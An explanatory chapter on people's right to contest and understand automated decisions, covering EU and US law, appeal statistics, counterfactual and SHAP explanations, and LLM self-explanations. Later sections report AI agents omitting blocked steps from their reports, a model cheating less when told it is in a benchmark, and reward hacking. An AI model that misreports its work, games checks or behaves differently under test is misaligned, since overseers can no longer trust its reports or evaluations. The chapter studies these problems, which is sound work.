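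On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because without one they could not effectively use their right to contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. A complex mathematical formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step (paragraph 59). The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining (paragraph 61).

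More practically, under paragraph 62 the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much a change in her personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had actually lived there for six, she would immediately know what to dispute. Testers can find out how such changes affect the result by varying the inputs, as with GOV-1, the imaginary hiring program.

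Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

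The judgment clearly helps applicants get explanations they can understand, but it does less to help them check those explanations. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to give CK the comparison scores, though it did say that the company must explain any real difference between the two results. A short, readable explanation is easier to fake than a formula, and an applicant who receives only that will often need an official to check it for her. The Court does not decide the dispute itself, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out. The case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK had won a final ruling, and the question there was still only whether she had received an explanation.

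### Where challenges fail

Notice can fail even when an agency sends a letter or message. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and it could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made without human involvement, it concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. Signs of failed notice include a high number of cases decided by default and people who learn of a decision only when money disappears from their wages or tax refund. Failed notice also produces very few complaints, so an agency that counts complaints may think the system is working well.

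Reasons are inadequate when they are too vague to dispute. CK could hardly argue with "equal weighting", since she couldn't tell from it which facts had hurt her or what would have helped. One sign of inadequate reasons is that very different applicants receive the same stock phrases. Another is that an applicant fixes the problem named in the refusal letter, applies again and is refused for a new reason. The plainest sign is an explanation that points to the opposite result, as CK's did.

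Even good reasons are little use if the person cannot see the data behind the decision. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category as a result. Companies may also disclose what a person typed into a form but leave out what they inferred about her. The Court of Justice said that CK's right of access would cover the credit profile itself, which partly solves this problem. An examiner can check for missing data by feeding the disclosed facts back into the system. If they don't reproduce the original score, either something has been left out or the system has changed.

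Human review is probably the easiest safeguard to offer on paper without providing it in practice. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could override the computer, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Staff had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

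A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions or that the system is rarely wrong, so it has to be compared with the system's error rate. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly, and all 10,000 ask for a review. If reviewers change 0.58 per cent of the decisions, they change 58, and at least 942 of the mistakes remain. An organisation can test whether reviewers are checking decisions properly by slipping in some that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

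The time spent on each case is another clue to whether human review is meaningful. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials of claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. Courts can also examine whether a human check was more than nominal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement Uber described in its deactivation of drivers accused of fraud was not much more than symbolic.

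Where the reviewer works also matters. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet produced the score and the phone operator decided whether to offer her a contract. A reviewer at Dun & Bradstreet could correct her score but couldn't give her the contract, while a reviewer at the operator could give her the contract but might know nothing about her except the score.

A remedy can fail by coming too late or by correcting only one case. An applicant who successfully appeals a rejection gains little if someone else has already started the job. Tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the rule stayed the same, so each new victim had to win the same argument from the beginning.

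### Article 86 of the AI Act

A manager who considers an AI ranking of job applicants and then rejects someone has probably not made a solely automated decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not help the applicant. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses this gap. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text, which covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

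Article 86 does not itself give her a reviewer. Its right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so CK would rely on the GDPR instead. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation should at least tell people enough to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting to be asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one.

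Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is hard to say whether anyone can use it yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had given that starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then kept it as the general starting date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions to the general date.

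The right in Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no system has that status yet. This argument is not very convincing, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The larger obstacle is Article 111(2), as the European Parliament and Council amended it. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, who include deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Every Annex III system making decisions today was in use before 2 December 2027, so on a literal reading none of their deployers has to answer a request under Article 86. After that date, the duty would cover only new or significantly redesigned systems, but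 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The regulation's preamble describes it as letting companies keep selling an unchanged design without additional obligations or certification, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes it similarly. A bank can tell someone what role its software played without redesigning it. But the words "this Regulation" cover the whole Act, so the text favors a deployer who wants to refuse to explain a decision. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not resolve the matter, because it gives August 2026 as the start date for most rules and December 2027 for the Annex III rules but does not mention Article 86.

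The postponement also delays the duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. The right to ask for an explanation has therefore formally begun, but many people may not know they have anything to ask about until that duty applies. Complaining may also be difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that, in summer 2026, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise some of these systems.

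### Rules in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its oldest relevant rules concern credit and apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, and lenders that cannot understand their own models are not exempt. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if it leaves her unsure whether the lender wanted a longer stay or a more recent move.

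If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it, which the agency generally has to investigate within 30 days. She therefore has better access to the reasons for a decision than CK had in 2019, but she has no right to make the lender reconsider.

Colorado tried to go further with a 2024 AI law that would have required deployers to give people notice, reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. The legislature delayed the law before it took effect, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the broad duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but keeps most of what people need to challenge a decision. Deployers must tell people when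 automated technology materially influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, let them correct inaccurate data and offer human review to the extent commercially reasonable. That last condition could greatly limit human review, because careful review is expensive and a business will usually be the first to judge what is reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

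California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must give notice before using the technology and explain on request how it produced a particular result. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

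California also has a useful definition of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Someone who approves a denial every 1.2 seconds would struggle to meet this test. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply to a business whose staff meet the test. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks and credit bureaus handle under federal law, so many people refused credit will have to rely on the federal rules.

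| Rules | Notice of automation | Reasons | Correction of data | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under Article 22(3) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Separate duty, from December 2027 | On request | No | No |
| US federal credit law | No | Principal reasons | Credit reports | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | After an unfavourable result | Yes | Where commercially reasonable |
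| California, from January 2027 | Before use | On request | Yes, under its general privacy law | One way to avoid offering an opt-out |

### How often people appeal and win

There is little good evidence about appeals against automated decisions, because organisations seldom publish which of their decisions involved software. Some of the best figures on appeals in general come from US health insurance, where insurers use algorithms in at least some of their decisions.

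Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans. In 2023 its insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these denials, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned, at least in part, about 9.6 per cent of all denials, or roughly 306,000.

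The 82 per cent overturn rate covers only denials that were appealed, and it can't be applied to all denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some denials are overturned because a doctor supplies a missing document. The share of all denials that were wrong would be 9.6 per cent if every unchallenged denial was correct, and 82 per cent if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as challenged ones. In the second case, more than two million people would have been wrongly denied and not appealed. Appeal statistics don't show where in this range the true figure falls. An insurer could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of unchallenged denials, which is roughly what Michigan did when it reviewed its fraud findings.

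Appeals are rarer still in the insurance plans Americans buy through the federal marketplace. KFF found that people with these plans appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. Claims for treatment already received differ from requests for advance approval, and many involve small sums. Even so, when people appeal so few denials, appeals will correct few mistakes, however fair the reviewer is.

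### Whether people need an explanation at all

Kate Vredenburgh gives the best-known philosophical defence of a right to an explanation, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It has roughly four steps.

1. People have a right to something if it protects an important enough interest of theirs at a cost that others can reasonably bear.
2. People who live under powerful institutions that they cannot easily leave have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to use knowledge of an institution's rules to pursue their own goals and to object when it treats them wrongly.
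3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest, and people need explanations to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh asks for explanations of both how the rules lead to the decision and what is supposed to justify them. This is more than Vaassen's argument about autonomy requires. The student who wanted a government job needed to know which of her choices would affect the selection. CK would also want to know why a fact like her address should count against her, since a rule can be predictable and still be unfair.

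In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people have no such right in most cases. The third step of the argument for the right is the most open to challenge, because people might be able to protect themselves without an explanation. Suppose CK could require the phone operator to reassess her from scratch, without the score, and the operator had to offer her the contract unless it could show good grounds for refusing. This would work even if the scoring system's developers did not understand it, because nobody would have to explain it. It would also avoid the risk of a plausible but false explanation.

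EU equality law has used a version of this approach since long before modern AI. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered a complaint about the Danish company Danfoss, which paid individual supplements that employees could not understand. Women earned 6.85 per cent less than men on average. The Court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency and the women in it earn less on average, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. This burden of proof gave the company a reason to make its pay system clearer.

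Shifting the burden of proof works especially well when the deployer can be asked to prove a specific fact. If the department behind Robodebt had had to prove what each person earned in each fortnight, most of the debts would have failed because yearly tax records do not contain that information, and nobody would have needed to explain averaging to the recipients.

Credit refusals are harder to contest, because nobody can prove whether CK would have paid her phone bill. The operator could argue that the high default rate among people with her score is proof enough. To answer, she would need the reasons for the decision, so that she could show that the score was wrong about her or relied on something it should not have used. The Danfoss approach is also of limited help, because the women in that case had a trade union and average pay figures, while a single refused applicant usually does not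 know how other people were treated.

A new assessment also doesn't help the student who is deciding what to study, since she has no decision to appeal yet. It helps only people who ask for it. If 88 per cent of the people whom insurers refuse never appeal, better appeals for the other 12 per cent will leave most mistakes uncorrected, unless the deployer has to justify its refusals even when nobody complains.

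Vredenburgh's third step therefore holds for planning ahead and for judgments, such as credit scores, that no one can check against a fact, but not for every decision. In those cases the person needs to know which facts about her counted and why they should count. If the developers cannot tell her this, the deployer can still have a human reassess CK, but it cannot give her the explanation that the Court of Justice says she is entitled to.

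## Explaining an output to someone without expertise

A lender can often work out what would have changed its decision even if nobody understands how its model works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people this information as a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. The Court of Justice later accepted that this kind of information could be a sufficient explanation for CK.

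Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, however, and the company decides which of them the applicant hears.

### How to compute a counterfactual

Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. Developers keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the data about one person until the output changes. In the method of Wachter and colleagues, a computer looks for the invented applicant x′ who makes this sum as small as possible:

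λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the list of facts about the real applicant, such as her income and debt.
- f is the trained model, so f(x′) is the score it would give the invented applicant.
- y′ is the target score, in this case the pass mark.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real applicant and the invented one.
- λ sets the penalty for missing the target. The computer raises it in steps until the invented applicant's score is close enough to y′.

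The distance has to combine euros with years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact k by that fact's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median gap between a person's income and the median income, so half of people have a smaller gap and half a larger one. If incomes vary widely, an extra €1,000 adds little to the distance.

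Suppose a lender uses the following formula, with money in thousands of euros and a pass mark of 60:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years at address

An applicant who earns €24,000, owes €8,000 and has lived at her address for 2 years scores 48 − 24 + 20 = 44, which is 16 points short. Any one of three changes would be enough. The table gives the distance of each change for two lenders that use the same formula but have different customers. Lender A's customers have MADs of €10,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and 3 years for time at address. Lender B's customers have MADs of €20,000, €4,000 and 1.5 years.

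| Change that reaches 60 | Distance for lender A | Distance for lender B |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000 more income | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| €5,334 less debt | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.6 more years at her address | 0.53 | 1.07 |

For lender A, the search would change the woman's time at her address. At λ = 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the computer leaves all her facts unchanged. At 0.01 it adds 1.43 years, for a score of 58.3, and at 1 it adds almost exactly 1.6 years, for a score of 59.98. Lender B would tell the same woman to earn more. The statements about her address, income and debt are all true for both lenders, and the method lets either lender choose a different measure of distance and tell her about her debt instead.

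Adding up the plain distances tends to select an invented applicant who differs in only a few facts, which keeps the explanation short. If lender A squared each distance before adding them up, the nearest invented applicant would earn about €2,200 more, owe about €530 less and have lived at her address a year longer.

The same search works on neural networks. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights, far too many to explain to a student. An early version of the search produced impossible students, including one with a grade point average of 8.4. The results became readable after they weighted the distances and restricted race to the two values in the data. For one black student, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student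 had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

This exposed the network's racial bias. But the counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, so someone who saw only those might conclude that race made no difference. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

### Scoring each fact's contribution

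The main alternative is to score how much each fact contributed to the output. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) describes two common methods. SHAP, which lenders use widely, divides the prediction among the facts using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs close to one applicant's and reports the formula's weights.

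SHAP measures contributions against a reference group. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) shows that, for a model that only adds up weighted factors, each contribution is the factor's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose lender A's average applicant earns €32,000, owes €6,000, has lived at one address for 3 years and scores 76. The average applicant who only just passes earns €27,000, owes €4,000, has lived at one address for 1.8 years and scores 60. The woman who scored 44 gets the following contributions.

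| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −16 | −6 | −10 | −32 |
| Applicants who just passed | −6 | −12 | +2 | −16 |

Her main problem is therefore income in one comparison and debt in the other. Her time at her address counts slightly in her favour in the second comparison, although lender A's nearest counterfactual involves staying there longer. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that official guidance on Regulation B, the US credit rule, suggests both comparisons as ways for a lender to choose its principal reasons. The paper adds that it is unclear whether lenders use either.

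She can use contributions to see what counted against her, which she needs to know if she wants to judge whether the decision was fair. A counterfactual describes a change that would have been enough to get a different decision. Barocas and colleagues point out that a search for the easiest change could hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something she can't change, such as her race.

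### When explanations of the same output differ

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction from different methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

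*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces much of this conflict to methods that calculate different quantities, so nobody should expect their results to match. The two comparisons in the table above also calculate different quantities, and both are correct. Knowing this doesn't help the applicant much, because the lender is unlikely to tell her which comparison it used.

The same method can also explain the same prediction differently for different models. Thackshanaramana B applied SHAP to pairs of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the two models' rankings of the facts had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the conflicts arose mainly between types. For example, a linear formula gives debt the same weight for everyone, while a decision tree can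 count it more heavily against people with low incomes. Thackshanaramana B also proves that when facts interact in this way, collecting more data will not remove the disagreement.

When two models make the same decision about a loan applicant but give different reasons, both explanations may be faithful, meaning that each describes what produced its own model's output. But the applicant shouldn't take either as a discovery about her finances, because she might have heard a different reason if the lender had bought the other model.

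### What the applicant can change

An applicant who learns that €8,000 more income would be enough may look for a better-paid job. If the job is in another city, her years at her address drop to zero and she scores 64 − 24 + 0 = 40, lower than before. If she stays at her address for a year and gets a raise of €3,000, she scores 54 − 24 + 30 = 60 and passes. The explanation mentioned only income, so she had no warning that moving would lower her score.

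Barocas and colleagues use a similar case, in which changing jobs resets a person's length of employment, to show that lenders can't assume one fact will change while the others stay the same. They identify several other assumptions that often fail:

- Distances in the data reflect effort. Paying off €5,334 may be easy for someone with savings and impossible for someone else.
- Only the loan matters to her. She may want a new job for its health insurance, whatever it does to her credit score.
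- More of a good thing always helps. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five.
- The model stays the same. By the time she has earned the extra money, the lender may have retrained it.
- The answer is yes or no. A counterfactual may tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan when she would only accept a cheap one.

Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated the facts as independent, partly because it is difficult to work out what causes what, and partly because they wanted people to be able to find errors in the data held about them. The assumption is reasonable for finding errors. If the woman really owes €2,000 and the lender recorded €8,000, correcting the mistake changes nothing else about her, and she scores 62. Counterfactuals are therefore more reliable for finding wrong data than for planning what to do next.

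A lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, her family and her plans, but few people would want a lender to collect all that. It could also give her several counterfactuals and let her choose. The three in the table would reveal the relative weight of every factor in the formula, and a company that regards its model as a trade secret may not accept that. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender has to accept anyone who makes the recommended change, even if it has since retrained the model. This seems a good rule for changes that take a few months. A lender could hardly keep the promise after a recession, so it would probably set an expiry date.

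### Explanations between opponents

These choices matter most when the company and the person receiving the explanation want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast a company that builds a skin cancer detector with a bank that refuses a loan. The company and the doctors who use the detector both want it to work, so the company has an incentive to choose the most helpful explanation. The bank would prefer one that the applicant can't use against it. They argue against relying on after-the-fact explanations in disputes like the one between the bank and the applicant.

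1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is correct.
2. A complicated model has no single correct reason for its output.
3. The company can therefore choose among many plausible explanations by choosing the method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself.
4. It will choose one that suits its interests, and an outsider has no way to show that the choice was wrong.

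Their experiments support the third step. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. When they switched to another type of model, fewer than half of one person's counterfactuals still worked. In a breast cancer dataset, they trained one classifier properly, to 96 per cent accuracy, and another on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. It was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which classifier was which.

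The second step is convincing for contribution scores, which depend on a choice of reference group that no fact settles, but less so for counterfactuals. Anyone who can run the model can check whether the woman would have passed with 3.6 years at her address. However, a dishonest lender could still mislead applicants without lying. If time at an address worked against a particular ethnic group, the lender could hide this by mentioning income in every refusal letter and never mentioning addresses.

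Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the company's explanations and test the model on applicants they choose themselves. Wachter and colleagues had already conceded that large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. But CK can't use an examiner's test results to work out what to dispute in her own case, so she still needs an explanation that somebody outside the company has checked.

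Commercial incentives alone won't make explanations useful to everyone a system affects. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) observes that companies have reasons to make explanations useful to the doctors who use their systems, but not to the patients whose insurance claims a system helps to deny.

### Chatbots and agents that explain themselves

Language models can explain an output in plain language and answer follow-up questions. Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with them to turn SHAP scores into sentences for call-centre staff and others. These sentences may be plausible without matching the scores, but the institution can at least check them against the scores. When a language model explains its own decision, there are usually no separate scores to check the explanation against.

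*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes tests in which language models had to produce counterfactuals for their own outputs. The models tended to offer changes that were valid but much larger than necessary, and when the changes were small, they often failed to alter the output. In the loan example, such a model might tell the woman that she would pass with an income of €200,000, which is true but doesn't help her, or that €26,000 would be enough, when it would leave her at 48. The models did not spontaneously try to predict how they would respond to the changed input, and instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

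*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The paper counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and finds that models' explanations of themselves do help. The two results are compatible, because an explanation that mentions debt can improve an observer's guesses about most other applicants and still be wrong about how much debt is too much. Someone who wants a general idea of how a chatbot judges applications may find its explanation useful, but an applicant near the pass mark needs the exact threshold.

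It is also unclear where such explanations come from. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. A model could give a reasonable account of its decision from general knowledge of how lenders behave, much as an outsider would. The paper also criticises common tests that delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the deletion caused the change. A bank running such a test should repeat it many times with and without the deletion.

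AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also report what they have done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

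Omissions are especially hard for a layperson to notice. Suppose an agent has to check twelve contracts, cannot open one of them, and reports that it found no problems in the contracts it reviewed. The report is true, but the user has no reason to doubt that it covers all twelve. This failure is easier to detect than an unfaithful reason, because the software can record which files the agent opened. The deployer should probably compare this record with the report automatically instead of relying on the agent to report the omission.

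### Whether lay readers benefit

Someone may still misuse an explanation that is faithful and well chosen. *CoAX* (2026) observed 20 undergraduates using explanations to work out how a model assigned labels based on facts such as alcohol content and vinegar taint. Some students learned patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the facts themselves. An applicant who did the same with refusal letters might notice that debt comes up often without learning whether her own debt was too high. The study did not test whether the explanations made the students better off.

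Larger, earlier experiments did measure performance, with discouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

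The participants in these experiments were using a model's advice. A refused applicant may be harder to persuade, because she is trying to challenge a decision and has a strong motive to look for mistakes. But legal training does not seem to solve the problem. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges found counterfactual explanations unintuitive and of limited help in understanding a case.

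### Whether AI faces a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the time people did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had been handed.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue that critics demand too much of AI because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer is expected to give practical reasons for a decision, such as that the applicant's debts are high relative to income, rather than describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues argue that society should want the same kind of reasons from algorithms. They think rules that require an account of a system's inner structure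 would demand more than is necessary or even helpful.

One reply is that people don't accept just any plausible story from each other. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) notes that humans are good at inventing reasons afterwards, but that others generally don't count these as adequate explanations. It argues that a practical explanation must be relevant to the question, help the listener act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. "The algorithm said no" fails this test, as does "because I said so" when a child asks for more sweets. None of these conditions requires describing the mechanism, so Besold and Uckelman can agree with Zerilli and colleagues on that point.

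Bordt and colleagues mention two differences between people and software that could justify a stricter standard for software. First, a hidden bias in a program that decides tens of thousands of university applications does more damage than the same bias in one admissions officer. Second, people learn whether to trust a human expert over many conversations, and they lose confidence in an expert who explains things badly. An applicant who receives one automated letter has no such history with the lender, which may never deal with her again.

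It is also practical to ask for more explanation from software than from people, because it is easier to provide. A bank can run its model on the same applicant a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier applications. The double-standard objection is therefore a good reason not to demand that laypeople receive an account of a system's inner workings, but it doesn't excuse a company that fails to check whether its stated reasons are true.

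### How to check an explanation

A deployer can carry out the following checks before sending explanations to people, and so can an examiner who can run the model.

1. Make the recommended change and run the model again. If the lender tells the woman that €8,000 more income would be enough, the model that refused her should accept her at €32,000.
2. Try the ways in which people would actually make the change. This includes moving to another city for a better job, getting halfway to the target and overshooting it.
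3. Change facts that the explanation leaves out. If her postcode alone can reverse the decision and no letter ever mentions postcodes, the company is selecting its reasons badly or dishonestly. For an AI agent, compare its report with the record of what it did.
4. Repeat the calculation. If the same method with the same reference group gives a different main reason on each run, the company shouldn't send any of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends confirming that two methods explain the same output, and divide the input into the same facts, before treating a difference between them as a conflict.
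5. Train a copy of the model on shuffled outcomes. If its explanations look the same as the real model's, they reveal little about what the real model learned.
6. Ask who chose the explanation, and when. A company that fixes its method and reference group in advance has less room to pick a convenient reason for each case.
7. Test the explanation on people like those who will receive it. Show them an applicant's file containing a deliberate error, such as a debt of €8,000 that should be €2,000, and see whether the explanation helps them find it.

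## Looking inside a model for aims its developer did not intend

All of those checks start from an output that somebody wants explained. A developer worried about misalignment, where a system pursues aims or shows tendencies its developer did not intend, often has no such output. The model may have passed every test so far, and the developer needs to know what it would do in untested situations. Some of the evidence may be inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal activity and weights to work out what it computes.

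### Why good test results can mislead

Developers can't train a model directly on what they want, because nobody has a formula for honesty or good judgment. They train it on a substitute, such as a score from human raters, another model or an automatic checker. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as a compressed version of the real objective, so very different outputs can get the same score. A flawed checker might score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce, and the model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developer wanted, just as the network that sorted tanks by the weather would have passed any test that used the same photographs.

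A capable model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in one test environment. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent (Fable 5.1). This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, developers who test the model in anything that resembles a benchmark will see less cheating than its users do.

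Rare failures can escape testing even if the model never recognises a test. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. If it then handled a million conversations a day, it would fail in about 1,000 of them. A failure that needs a specific trigger may never occur in testing at all. OpenAI's published report on its test results, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

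### Probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through dozens of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off this list. To build a probe for false statements, for example, researchers would do the following:

1. Collect sentences that they know to be true or false.
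2. Run the model on the sentences and record *h* at one layer.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make p = σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for the false sentences and close to 0 for the true ones.
4. Check the probe on new sentences, preferably about other subjects.

The term w·h multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *h* had only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the probe's estimate is an 82 per cent chance that the sentence is false. The model doesn't change at any point.

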